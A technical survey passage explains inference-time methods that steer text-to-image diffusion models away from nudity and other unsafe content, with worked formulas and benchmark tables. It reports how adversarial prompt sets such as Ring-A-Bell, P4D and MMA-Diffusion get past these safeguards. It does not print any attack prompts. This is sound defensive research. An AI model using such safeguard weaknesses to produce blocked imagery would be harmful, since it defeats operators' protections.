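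In the earlier example, the network predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with one, so guidance with $s = 3$ gives 1.1. If the prediction for "nudity" is 0.6, the negative prompt lowers the result to 0.6 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.6) = 0.3. If the prediction for "nudity" is only 0.3, the result is 0.9, still below 1.1. The negative prompt therefore changes the image even where nudity has little to do with the prompt.

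Schramowski and colleagues tested a negative prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4 using the prompts in the sexual category of I2P. The share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged fell from 35% to 12%. They object that the images always differ a lot from the originals, and that a service which fills the negative prompt with safety terms takes the feature away from its users.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues released in 2022, pushes only where the prompt is heading towards unwanted content. It keeps the prediction without a prompt and computes a third prediction for a text that describes unwanted content. Their standard text lists 20 themes, including hate, suicide, nudity, blood, drug use and theft, and an operator can edit the list. The sampler then computes

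$$\bar{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) - \gamma_t\big], \qquad \gamma_t = \mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_-) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big]$$

When the safety term $\gamma_t$ is zero, this is ordinary guidance. Otherwise the sampler subtracts the change that the unwanted text would make. The factor μ sets how much to subtract, separately for every number in the latent:

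$$\mu = \begin{cases} \min\big(1,\ s_S\,|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_-)|\big) & \text{if } \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_-) < \lambda \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(The paper's formula prints a maximum where this one has a minimum, but its text describes a cap at 1.)

The medium setting uses a threshold λ of 0.01 and a safety scale $s_S$ of 1,000. In the example with a prediction of 0.6 for the unwanted text, the difference is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is below the threshold. The scaled difference is far above 1 in size, so μ is capped at 1 and $\gamma_t$ is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The result is 0.2 + 3 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.1. If the prediction for the unwanted text is 0.3, the difference is 0.2, so μ is zero and the result stays at 1.1. This is the advantage over a negative prompt, which changed the result in this case too. Because the safety scale is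 so large, μ reaches its cap for any difference that is below the threshold and larger than 0.001 in size, so it works almost like an on-off switch.

The switch can miss cases where the prompt and the unwanted text move a value in the same direction, because the threshold applies to the signed difference. Suppose the prompt lowers a value from 0.2 to −0.1 and the unwanted text lowers it to −0.2. The difference is +0.1, so SLD does not correct it.

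Two further settings control timing. During a warm-up period at the start, SLD computes the safety term without applying it. The weak setting waits 15 steps, the medium one 10, the strong one 7 and the maximum one none. Momentum then strengthens any push that keeps pointing the same way. The sampler keeps a running average ν of past safety terms and adds a share $s_m$ of it to the current one:

$$\gamma_t = \mu\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_-) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big] + s_m \nu_t, \qquad \nu_{t+1} = \beta_m \nu_t + (1 - \beta_m)\gamma_t$$

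The strong setting has $s_m = 0.5$ and $\beta_m = 0.7$. If the basic push is 0.4 at every step, the total grows from 0.4 to 0.46, then to about 0.51, and approaches 0.8. The average also builds up during the warm-up, so when the safety term takes effect, it can already be strong enough to undo a figure laid out in the early steps.

On the sexual category of I2P, the share of flagged images fell from 35% to 23% with the weak setting, 14% with the medium, 9% with the strong and 6% with the maximum. Schramowski and colleagues observed that the medium setting tends to put a nude figure in something like a bikini, while stronger settings produce something closer to a dress. The weak setting may leave nudity in oil paintings untouched, which an adult artist might prefer.

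The maximum setting raises λ to 1. Nearly every difference is then below the threshold, μ is close to 1 almost everywhere, and without momentum the formula reduces to

$$\bar{\epsilon} \approx \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_-)\big]$$

Only the first term distinguishes SLD from a negative prompt, which is consistent with Schramowski and colleagues' finding that the two often changed images to a similar extent. SLD got its best safety figures by giving up most of the selectivity it was designed to have.

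These results were strong for 2022, but they come from prompts that ordinary users wrote. SLD does much worse on prompts designed to defeat a safeguard.

### Deciding how strongly to push

Steering every image away from the unwanted concept with the same strength distorts harmless images, because that strength has to be enough for the worst prompt. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) estimates at every step how much of the concept the image will contain, and steers only as strongly as that estimate requires.

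They start from the probability that someone looking at the finished image would find the concept in it. Bayes' rule turns this into a comparison between how likely the image is under the unwanted text and how likely it is under no text at all. A diffusion model can't easily compute either likelihood, but the distances between its noise predictions give an estimate. Apart from a weight that depends on the timestep, each step contributes

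$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t) \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_-) \rVert^2$$

The score for deciding whether to intervene is the squared difference between the predictions with and without the prompt, minus the squared difference between the predictions for the prompt and for the unwanted text. It is large when the prompt moves the prediction far from the one without a prompt and close to the one for the unwanted text. For example, if the predictions are 0.2 for no prompt, 0.5 for the prompt and 0.6 for "nudity", the score is 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.08. If the prediction for "nudity" is −0.1 instead, the score is 0.3² − 0.6² = −0.27, and there is no reason to intervene.

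The full presence score, CP, averages these contributions over the steps so far and adds a look-ahead term, which the method calculates from the clean latent that the current prediction implies. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the method makes the smallest change to the noise prediction that brings it back to τ. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \omega\,\Delta, \qquad \omega = \frac{\text{CP} - \tau}{k\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}, \qquad \Delta = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_-) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

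Here k weights the look-ahead term. In the example, Δ is 0.4. With k = 1 and no earlier steps, the score is half of 0.08, or 0.04. If τ is 0.01, then ω is 0.03 / 0.16, or about 0.19, and the prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.425. In practice, Choi and colleagues multiply ω by a factor greater than one, which worked better against attacks.

An earlier method, Dynamic Negative Guidance, also varies the push, but in proportion to the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability of the concept. The odds are 9 when p is 0.9 and 99 when p is 0.99, so a small error in p can multiply the push by 11. In Concept Removal Guidance, the push grows only linearly with the excess over the threshold.

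Choi and colleagues tested the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several collections of adversarial prompts. The Ring-A-Bell prompts come from a genetic algorithm, the P4D prompts from a search for prompts that get past a safeguarded model, and the MMA-Diffusion prompts from an attack on safety filters. They counted an attack as successful if NudeNet detected nudity in the image with a score above 0.6. They calculated FID by comparing images generated from COCO captions with the unmodified model's output.

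| Method | Ring-A-Bell (16 tokens) | P4D | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 92.6% | 85.4% | 94.9% | – |
| SLD, maximum setting | 78.9% | 78.8% | 88.5% | 62.59 |
| Fixed negative guidance | 21.1% | 33.8% | 45.3% | 51.74 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 22.1% | 22.5% | 13.9% | 55.97 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 1.1% | 2.6% | 16.4% | 36.05 |

Concept Removal Guidance is safer and less disruptive than fixed guidance, so its gains don't come simply from applying stronger guidance. It also lowered the attack success rate on P4D to 6.0% in SDXL and in Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model whose denoiser is a transformer. However, these attacks were prepared in advance, and Choi and colleagues warn that an attacker who adapts to the method might get past it. They also note that the score measures the presence of whatever the operator wrote in the negative prompt, rather than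 harm.

In this comparison, fixed negative guidance clearly beats SLD, the reverse of what Schramowski and colleagues found. The wording could be part of the reason, since Choi and colleagues' negative prompt contains seven terms, all about sex or nudity, whereas SLD's standard text covers many kinds of content, including theft and cruelty. One experiment also used adversarial prompts, while the other used I2P.

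### Removing unsafe directions from the text embedding

A text-embedding edit acts earlier, on the vectors that the text encoder passes to the denoiser. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats unsafe meaning as a subspace, or set of directions, and removes those directions from the embeddings of selected tokens.

The operator first lists unsafe terms. The list for nudity has 17, including "Pornography", "Erotic Art" and "Seductive". It also includes "Sexual Orientation", which doesn't describe any particular image and could lead the method to alter harmless prompts about gay people. The terms' embeddings are the columns of a matrix $C$. They span the unsafe subspace, and the projection onto it is $P_C = C(C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top$.

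SAFREE then has to find the tokens responsible for unsafe meaning. It leaves out one token at a time, averages the embeddings of the others, and measures how far this average lies from the unsafe subspace:

$$d_i = \lVert (I - P_C)\,\bar{p}_{\setminus i} \rVert$$

If leaving out "naked" moves the rest of the prompt away from the unsafe subspace, then "naked" was bringing the prompt closer to that subspace. SAFREE selects a token when its $d_i$ is more than 1% above the average for the other tokens.

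It subtracts from each selected token the part that lies in the unsafe subspace. With the numbers from the earlier example, a single direction (0.6, 0.8) and a vector (2, 1), SAFREE subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the unsafe direction. A second projection then moves the token back into the space spanned by the prompt's own averages, so that it remains compatible with the rest of the sentence. (The two spaces need not be at right angles, so the second projection can restore a little of what the first removed.)

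Changing the embedding at every denoising step could damage harmless images, so SAFREE limits the number of steps to

$$t' = 10 \cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(1 - \cos(p, p_{\text{proj}})\big)$$

where $p$ is the original embedding and $p_{\text{proj}}$ the projected one. The more the projection changes the prompt, the longer the edit applies. The range is narrow, however. The formula gives 5 when the projection changes nothing and about 7 when the two embeddings are at right angles.

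Besides editing the text embedding, SAFREE weakens certain visual features during denoising. It represents these features as frequencies and targets those it associates with the unsafe prompt. Its results therefore don't measure how much the projection would achieve alone.

*Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, 2025) reports that SAFREE reduced the share of I2P images with nudity from 17.80% to 1.45% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with NudeNet's threshold at 0.45. Adversarial prompts got past SAFREE more often. In tests by Choi and colleagues, 52.9% of the attacks in P4D and 61.1% of those in MMA-Diffusion still produced nudity. For Ring-A-Bell, Choi and colleagues found success rates between 36.8% and 52.6% on its three versions, while *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (Tan, Cai and Asif, 2026) measured 8.8% with the same detector threshold. Ring-A-Bell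 also succeeded less often on the unmodified model in that paper, at 74.7%, so the two groups may have used different selections of prompts.

SAFREE also seems to work less well on newer models. *InGuard* (2026) tested it on five of them, using a mixture of content that included gore and copyrighted characters, and had a vision-language model judge the images. The reported share of unsafe images that SAFREE made safe ranged from 21.4% in HunyuanImage-2.1 to 58.2% in FLUX.2-klein.

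### Detecting a phrase and moving it

In *SteerDiff*, Zhang, He and Chen (2024) move an unsafe phrase towards a specific safe meaning, whereas SAFREE only removes a component. They collected unsafe terms from Midjourney's list of banned words and from CoPro, the dataset behind Latent Guard, and added more with a language model. GPT-4 then wrote a safe counterpart for each term, such as "saved" for "killed".

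At generation time, a small classifier first examines the prompt's token embeddings through a sliding window. It checks single tokens and also short runs of them, because a phrase such as "screw you" is hostile although neither word is hostile alone. If the classifier flags a phrase, SteerDiff changes its embedding $e$ to

$$e_{\text{steered}} = \varepsilon W e + (1 - \varepsilon)\,e$$

Here W is a matrix that Zhang, He and Chen fitted so that multiplying an unsafe term's embedding by W approximates the embedding of its safe counterpart. The number ε, which does not denote noise here, sets how far the phrase's embedding moves, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full distance). Because ε is the same for every prompt, a borderline phrase moves as far as a blatant one. The matrix also covers all concepts at once, so an operator can't suppress violence while allowing nudity.

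A prompt that the classifier doesn't flag passes through unchanged. When Zhang, He and Chen used the method to remove Van Gogh's style, the LPIPS distance was 0.46 for Van Gogh prompts and 0.00 for prompts about other painters.

The SteerDiff paper also compares the method with a plain keyword list made from the unsafe terms in its training data. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the sexual category of I2P, the list reduced the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged from 46.29% to 21.59%, and SteerDiff reduced it to 6.89%. This suggests that unsafe content is much easier to detect from embeddings than from spelling. Another table in the paper reports 16.33% for SteerDiff on the same category. SLD's figures also differ between the two tables, by a factor of about 2.5, so the test conditions probably differed, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

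The classifier's accuracy is suspiciously high. It identified 99.77% of the I2P prompts as unsafe and 99.90% of the COCO captions as safe, even though most I2P prompts contain no offensive wording. The classifier may partly have learned to distinguish captions from art prompts, because its training data used COCO captions as safe examples, and captions such as "a man riding a horse" look quite different from the prompts digital artists write. A test on harmless art prompts would show whether this happened.

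### Steering features of the text encoder

Kim and Ghadiyaram's own method changes the text encoder's hidden activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many, on the tenth of the encoder's twelve layers in Stable Diffusion 1.4. To steer, they encode a text about the concept, $x_C$, find the features that it activates, and add a multiple of them to the activations $x$ of the user's prompt:

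$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda \cdot \text{ENC}(x_C)\big)$$

ENC turns activations into features, and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns features back into activations. Here λ is a steering strength, not SLD's threshold. For nudity, $x_C$ encodes a list of nine terms and λ is −0.5, so the method subtracts the list's feature activations at half strength. It subtracts the same amount from every prompt, so it can't miss a prompt as a detector can, but it also alters harmless ones.

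The share of I2P images with nudity fell from 17.80% to 0.36%, again with NudeNet's threshold at 0.45. Weaker steering reduced the share less, to 2.59% with λ at −0.1 and 0.87% with λ at −0.3. Steering with features from the fourth layer, which probably represent meaning less fully, reduced it only to 3.85% at full strength.

Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the autoencoder on the I2P prompts and also used I2P to compare layers and strengths, so the 0.36% figure is optimistic. A plain negative prompt reached 0.74% in the same comparison. If each of the 4,703 prompts produced one image, the difference is about 18 images. The adversarial results are more convincing because those prompts were not in the training data. On MMA-Diffusion, attacks succeeded 6.0% of the time, down from 95.7%. The method adds 0.14 seconds to an image that takes about three seconds, compared with 1.22 seconds for SAFREE.

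The table gives the main nudity result for each method. All the results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the prompts and detectors differ too much to rank the methods.

| Method | What it changes | Prompts | Detector | Without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | Noise prediction | I2P, sexual | Q16 or NudeNet | 35% → 12% |
| SLD, maximum | Noise prediction | I2P, sexual | Q16 or NudeNet | 35% → 6% |
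| Concept Removal Guidance | Noise prediction | P4D | NudeNet, 0.6 | 85.4% → 2.6% |
| SAFREE | Text embedding and visual features | I2P | NudeNet, 0.45 | 17.80% → 1.45% |
| SteerDiff | Text embedding | I2P, sexual | Q16 or NudeNet | 46.29% → 6.89% or 16.33% |
| Concept Steerers | Text encoder's activations | I2P | NudeNet, 0.45 | 17.80% → 0.36% |

### Is this representation steering?

Researchers classify SLD and SAFREE in different ways. Tan and colleagues group both under inference-time steering. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) treats SLD as a latent-space safeguard and SAFREE as a text-space one. Gong (2026), in *Dynamic Eraser for Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, counts SLD among methods that correct intermediate features and SAFREE among those that manipulate tokens.

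These methods are arguably all representation steering, because each changes numbers that the model computes between the prompt and the picture. A text embedding is an intermediate representation, just like an activation in the denoiser, and methods for editing either use the same mathematics. For example, subtracting a direction from a token is the same operation as subtracting it from an image patch. Concept Steerers even edits hidden activations, though not those of the denoiser.

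The argument against calling these methods internal steering is that the denoiser runs normally. SAFREE's projection and SteerDiff give it a different input, and SLD changes its output after the last layer. These changes do affect its hidden activations indirectly, because a new text embedding alters the keys and values in cross-attention, and a new noise prediction alters the next step's latent. But rewording the prompt has the same indirect effect, so if that were enough to count as steering, a prompt filter that rewrites requests would count too.

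It seems most sensible to count these methods as representation steering in the broad sense, and to keep the name activation steering for methods that change the denoiser's hidden activations directly. For a service, the information a method uses matters more than its label. The edits made by SAFREE's projection and SteerDiff depend on the text alone, while those made by SLD and Concept Removal Guidance also depend on the image as it forms.

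### When the prompt gives no sign

This difference matters when a prompt's encoding contains no clear sign of a concept that the image would show. SAFREE edits only tokens that stand out from the others, so if all the words are equally innocuous, the original embedding reaches the denoiser. SteerDiff also makes no change if its classifier finds no unsafe phrase. In these cases, both methods miss the unwanted concept, as a prompt filter would.

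Text-based edits, like prompt filters, also do not depend on the starting noise, so SAFREE's projection and SteerDiff make the same edit in every run of a prompt, including runs that would have produced a harmless image.

Guidance can do better because its predictions depend on the noisy latent as well as the text. Once a nude figure begins to appear, the prediction for "nudity" should move closer to the prediction for the prompt, whatever the prompt's wording. Schramowski and colleagues' experiment with "japanese body", a prompt that doesn't mention nudity, fits this explanation. SLD's strong setting reduced the share of nude images from more than 75% to 12.0%, and the average across 50 countries from 35% to 9.25%. Countries whose images contained more nudity before steering still tended to have more afterwards.

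Prompts whose encoding has no trace of the concept may be less common than this argument suggests. Most I2P prompts are implicit, yet SAFREE removed most of the nudity from the images they produced. Yoon and colleagues point out that even an unreadable adversarial prompt passes through the same embedding space as any other text, but the success of MMA-Diffusion against SAFREE shows that an unsafe prompt's embedding needn't lie where a list of unsafe words would place it.

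Guidance also relies on a written description of what to avoid, and this can fail. *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) examines models already fine-tuned to forget a concept. Such a model may no longer connect the word "nudity" with the nude images it can still produce, so a negative prompt provides little guidance. The paper therefore replaces the written terms in both SLD and SAFREE with an embedding learned from unsafe images.

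Other methods get their signal from the image. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) adjusts the text embedding during generation using an external safety classifier, which can detect visual cues that aren't evident from the prompt. Tan and colleagues decode a preview of the finished image at each step and use a vision-language model to estimate the probability that it contains nudity. If the probability exceeds 50%, they push the latent in the direction that lowers it. On MMA-Diffusion, this reduced the attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 11.5%, compared with 59.0% for SAFREE. It also raised the time per image from 4.0 to 10.3 seconds.

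Gong found that the first cross-attention layer in the middle of the denoising U-Net reliably distinguishes sensitive content, even in the early steps. The method compares a prompt's features in that layer with the averages for sensitive and normal prompts. If the prompt's features are too close to the sensitive average, the method corrects both the text embedding and the activations in later cross-attention layers.

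## Steering vectors inside the denoising network

Activation steering needs a vector that represents the concept and a rule for where, when and how strongly to apply it inside the denoiser. Researchers had found usable vectors by 2022, and much of the later work has focused on the rule for applying them.

### Directions in the bottleneck

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, looked for steering vectors in the bottleneck of the U-Net, the middle of the network, where the grid of activations is smallest. They named the activations there h-space. A vector in h-space that adds a smile to one face also adds a smile to other faces (homogeneity), a longer vector adds a broader smile (linearity), and the same direction works at different denoising steps (consistency across timesteps). They also list robustness, meaning that the edited images stay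 realistic.

Their editing method changes only part of each denoising step. A common sampler called DDIM computes the next latent as a sum of two terms:

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t$$

Here $P_t$ is the current estimate of the finished image, $D_t$ points back towards the noise, and $\bar{\alpha}$ measures how much of the image remains under the noise at a given timestep. Both terms depend on the predicted noise, but with opposite signs. If $\bar{\alpha}$ rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in one step, increasing the noise prediction by 1 lowers the first term by 0.72 and raises the second by 0.69, so the changes almost cancel. Kwon and colleagues edit the activations when computing $P_t$ but not $D_t$, which gives the edit a much larger effect.

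Researchers still use h-space. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) reports that images in different artists' styles form separate clusters there, even when the images are noisy, and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on Kwon and colleagues' sampler for image editing. The early methods had practical drawbacks for safety, however. Some needed a classifier or paired examples for each new concept. Others found directions automatically, but a person had to work out what each one meant, and there might not be one for nudity.

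Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, learn a vector for any concept the model can already draw. To learn "female", they have Stable Diffusion generate 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a woman". They add noise to these images and have the same model predict the noise from a vaguer prompt, "a photo of a person", while they add a trainable vector c to the bottleneck activations. The model's parameters stay fixed, and training changes only c:

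$$c^* = \arg\min_c\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \text{“a photo of a person”}, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

The vaguer prompt doesn't say that the person is a woman, so c can reduce the error by supplying that information. The learned vector also works with other prompts. For example, Li and colleagues learned a vector for "running" from pictures of dogs, and adding it when generating images of other animals, and even people, showed them running.

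To remove nudity, they learned an "anti-sexual" vector. They generated images from "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as a negative prompt, then learned the vector that reproduces those images without the negative prompt. They add this vector to the bottleneck at every generation step. Learning a "sexual" vector and subtracting it worked less well, possibly because subtraction doesn't specify what should replace the nudity, whereas the anti-sexual vector was learned from images of clothed people.

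Using an anti-sexual and an anti-violence vector together reduced the share of I2P images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged from 41% to 27%, and from 38% to 22% in the sexual category. In the same test, SLD reached 15% alone and 9% with the vectors. Adding the vectors to SLD removed content that SLD alone missed, but the vectors alone were less effective than SLD.

Steering only the bottleneck may not be enough, because a U-Net's skip connections carry information around it. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) notes that h-space doesn't completely determine the image. Diffusion transformers generally have no such bottleneck. Later methods steer cross-attention instead, which occurs at many layers.

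### Editing only while the concept forms

Li and colleagues add the same vector to every image at every step. *Towards Safe Concept Transfer of Multi-Modal Diffusion via Causal Representation Editing* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) edits only the images that need it, and only at the steps in which the unwanted concept forms.

Dong and colleagues worked with Kosmos-G, a system that accepts reference images as well as text. A user can upload a painting by Van Gogh and ask for a dog in the style of the picture. A filter that checks only the text misses this request because the prompt doesn't name Van Gogh. When Dong and colleagues added phrases such as "without Van Gogh style" to the prompts, the share of images in which classifiers recognised the forbidden style rose from 33% to 47% on average.

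Causal Representation Editing computes each cross-attention output twice. The first calculation uses the user's prompt and gives the output A. The second uses an example of the unwanted concept and gives $\tilde{A}$. The method then subtracts the part of A that lies along $\tilde{A}$:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A - \frac{A \cdot \tilde{A}}{\lVert \tilde{A} \rVert^2}\,\tilde{A}$$

If A is (3, 4) and $\tilde{A}$ is (2, 0), their dot product is 6 and the squared length of $\tilde{A}$ is 4. The method subtracts 6/4 × (2, 0) = (3, 0) from A, which leaves (0, 4).

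Before any of this happens, a classifier checks the reference image for the unwanted concept. If it finds nothing, generation runs normally.

Dong and colleagues choose the steps by searching in advance for each concept's "causal period". They begin with the edit switched on at every step. Starting from the noisiest step, they switch it off one step at a time and use the classifier to see whether the concept returns. The period starts at the first step where switching the edit off makes a noticeable difference. They find the last necessary step by repeating the search from the other end. For a run of 50 steps, this search takes at most about 50 trials, compared with about 10¹⁵ for testing every combination.

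Restricting the edit in this way nearly halves the computation it needs. Generating 100 images took 246 seconds with the method and 226 without it. The average rate at which classifiers recognised the forbidden styles fell from 33% to 2%, and for ten kinds of object, including churches and parachutes, it fell from 36% to zero. On the sexual category of I2P, 7% of the method's images were inappropriate, compared with 14% for SLD.

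Like a prompt filter, the method suffers from its classifier's misses and false alarms. The vector $\tilde{A}$ is also rather crude, because it represents everything in the example. If the example is a Van Gogh painting of a church, the vector represents the church as well as the style.

### Building a vector from pairs of prompts

Gaintseva and colleagues address both problems in CASteer, presented at ICLR in 2026. Each steering vector is the difference between the average for examples with the concept and the average for examples without it, so whatever the two sets have in common should cancel. CASteer needs no separate classifier, because a dot product measures how much of the concept each patch contains.

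The method starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they mention the unwanted concept. For nudity, it combines 15 subjects, such as "a girl" and "two men", with 14 contexts, such as "on a beach" and "playing guitar", which gives 210 pairs. One prompt in a pair might be "a girl on a beach" and the other "a girl on a beach, nudity". Both images in a pair start from the same random noise, so they should differ less in composition than two unrelated images.

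While the model generates the images, Gaintseva and colleagues record the output of every cross-attention layer at every denoising step. They average each output over all patches of an image, and then over all 210 images with the concept and all 210 without it. For each layer i and step t, this gives two average vectors, $\bar{c}^{+}_{it}$ and $\bar{c}^{-}_{it}$. The steering vector is their difference, scaled to length one:

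$$s_{it} = \frac{\bar{c}^{+}_{it} - \bar{c}^{-}_{it}}{\lVert \bar{c}^{+}_{it} - \bar{c}^{-}_{it} \rVert}$$

Suppose the average activations at some layer and step are (1.5, 2) with nudity and (−0.5, 2) without it. The difference is (2, 0), which scaled to length 1 gives the steering vector (1, 0). The second number might represent the beach, which appears in both prompts, so it cancels in the subtraction.

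(The paper's formula divides by the squared length instead, which would give (0.5, 0). This looks like a misprint, since the text calls the operation L2 normalisation and the later formulas only work for a vector of length one. Dong and colleagues' formula does need the squared length, because they leave their vector unscaled.)

Averaging over patches dilutes the difference between images with and without nudity, because a nude figure may fill only part of the picture and the average also includes patches of sand and sky. Scaling the difference to length one restores its size, and averaging over many pairs reduces the remaining noise. In tests with Snoopy, Gaintseva and colleagues found that 50 pairs were enough and that three different sets of prompts gave similar results.

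The cancellation isn't perfect. One experiment tested what a set of steering vectors contained by replacing all cross-attention outputs with them, so that the model received no other information about the prompt. The vectors for "hat" produced people in hats, all of them women. The prompt pairs were of the form "a girl with a hat" and "a girl", so the girl should have cancelled out. Vectors for nudity may similarly retain something about people in general, because every prompt pair used to make them describes people.

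*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) makes a related criticism of methods that edit cross-attention values, arguing that removing everything along a concept's direction also removes visual structure that other concepts share.

### Subtracting in proportion

Subtracting the same amount of a steering vector from every patch is the simplest method, but it fails because patches and prompts differ in how much of the concept they contain. Gaintseva and colleagues give the example of "an angry man" and "a furious man". An amount that removes the anger from the first prompt may be too small for the second, and would be too large for a patch of wall behind either man.

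CASteer takes the dot product of the steering vector s with a patch's cross-attention output c and subtracts in proportion:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c - \beta\,(s \cdot c)\,s$$

The steering strength β is the same for all patches.

If s = (1, 0) and a patch has the activation (3, 4), the dot product is 3, so the patch contains three units of the concept. With β = 1, CASteer subtracts (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4), which contains none of the concept. With β = 2, it subtracts (6, 0) and leaves (−3, 4). The second number, which represents everything unrelated to the concept, stays at 4 in both cases.

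The edit multiplies the amount of the concept by 1 − β. A strength β of 0.5 halves it, 1 removes it, and 2 reverses its sign. Reversing the sign reflects the activation, as if in a mirror at right angles to s. The reflected activation (−3, 4) has length 5, like the original (3, 4), whereas removing the concept gives (0, 4), which has length 4. Gaintseva and colleagues chose β = 2 partly because it preserves the activation's length.

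Their tests support subtracting in proportion. Subtracting a constant two units to remove Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy only from 78.5 to 72.7, while the proportional rule with β = 2 lowered it to 45.8. These scores apparently include the factor of 2.5 that many papers on steering leave out. The constant subtraction also did more damage to unrelated images. When they used each rule to remove nudity and generated images from ordinary COCO captions, FID was 55.3 with the constant and 13.3 with the proportional rule, compared with 14.0 for the unmodified model.

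### Clipping at zero

The proportional rule can add nudity to a patch when the dot product is negative. For example, a patch with the activation (−2, 4) has a dot product of −2 with the steering vector (1, 0), so it contains no nudity. With β = 2, the formula subtracts 2 × (−2) × (1, 0) = (−4, 0), which changes the activation to (2, 4). The dot product is now 2, which means the edit has added nudity to the patch.

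Gaintseva and colleagues prevent this by setting negative dot products to zero:

$$c_{\text{new}} = c - \max(\beta\,(s \cdot c),\ 0)\,s$$

The patch (−2, 4) now stays as it is, and (3, 4) still becomes (−3, 4).

Clipping should matter little when β = 1, because the unclipped rule then turns (−2, 4) into (0, 4), which contains none of the concept. It should matter more as β rises, because the same patch would become (6, 4) at β = 4. The NudeNet counts on I2P largely follow this pattern. The table also covers SDXL and SANA, a newer model whose denoiser is a transformer. Its last column gives the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on COCO captions with clipped nudity steering.

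| β | SDXL, unclipped | SDXL, clipped | SANA, unclipped | SANA, clipped | SD 1.4, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 282 | 282 | 91 | 91 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86 | 89 | 20 | 17 | 13.7 |
| 1.5 | 51 | 49 | 11 | 6 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 27 | 26 | 9 | 2 | 13.0 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 13 | 9 | 2 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 16 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 20.1 |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 21 | 2 | 36.5 |

In SANA, the unclipped count rises again from 9 to 21 as β increases from 2.5 to 4, while the clipped count stays at 2. Gaintseva and colleagues suggest that, as in the example, strong unclipped steering adds nudity to patches with a negative dot product.

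At β = 1, each cross-attention output should contain none of the concept along s, yet 86 detections remain in SDXL. A single direction per layer may miss some of what makes an image look nude, and other layers can rebuild a figure from information already in the latent. Raising β above 1, which makes the amount of the concept along s negative, probably helps because it counteracts what the edit missed.

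Stable Diffusion 1.4's FID worsens quickly above β = 2, whereas the newer SDXL and SANA keep nearly the same FID even at β = 4. These results give β = 2 some empirical support, in addition to the argument about length, but the same value wouldn't suit every model.

Clipping at zero also assumes that patches without the concept have dot products near or below zero, which the method does not guarantee. Suppose the averages had been (5, 2) with nudity and (3, 2) without it. The steering vector would again be (1, 0), but a typical patch without nudity would have a dot product of about 3 with it, so CASteer would change that patch substantially. The Snoopy maps, in which unrelated pictures had low values everywhere, suggest that the assumption held for that concept in the layer tested.

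### The nudity results

In the main experiment, Gaintseva and colleagues steered every cross-attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using the 210 prompt pairs and β = 2. The NudeNet count on I2P fell from 646 to 12 without clipping and to 7 with clipping.

| Body part | No steering | Unclipped | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female breasts | 183 | 5 | 4 |
| Female genitalia | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Male breasts | 46 | 0 | 0 |
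| Male genitalia | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Buttocks | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| Feet | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| Bellies | 171 | 0 | 0 |
| Armpits | 129 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 646 | 12 | 7 |

More than half of the original detections were of feet, bellies and armpits, which many services would allow. The method removed almost all of these, so it covers people up more than a rule against nudity requires. In the remaining categories, which match what most people mean by nudity, the count fell from 304 to 7.

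In the same comparison, SLD's medium setting left 212 detections, and the best weight-editing method, AdvUnlearn, left 23. The difference between 7 and 12 detections across 4,703 prompts is too small to show on its own that clipping helps in this model. Results for hate, violence and other categories were considerably weaker.

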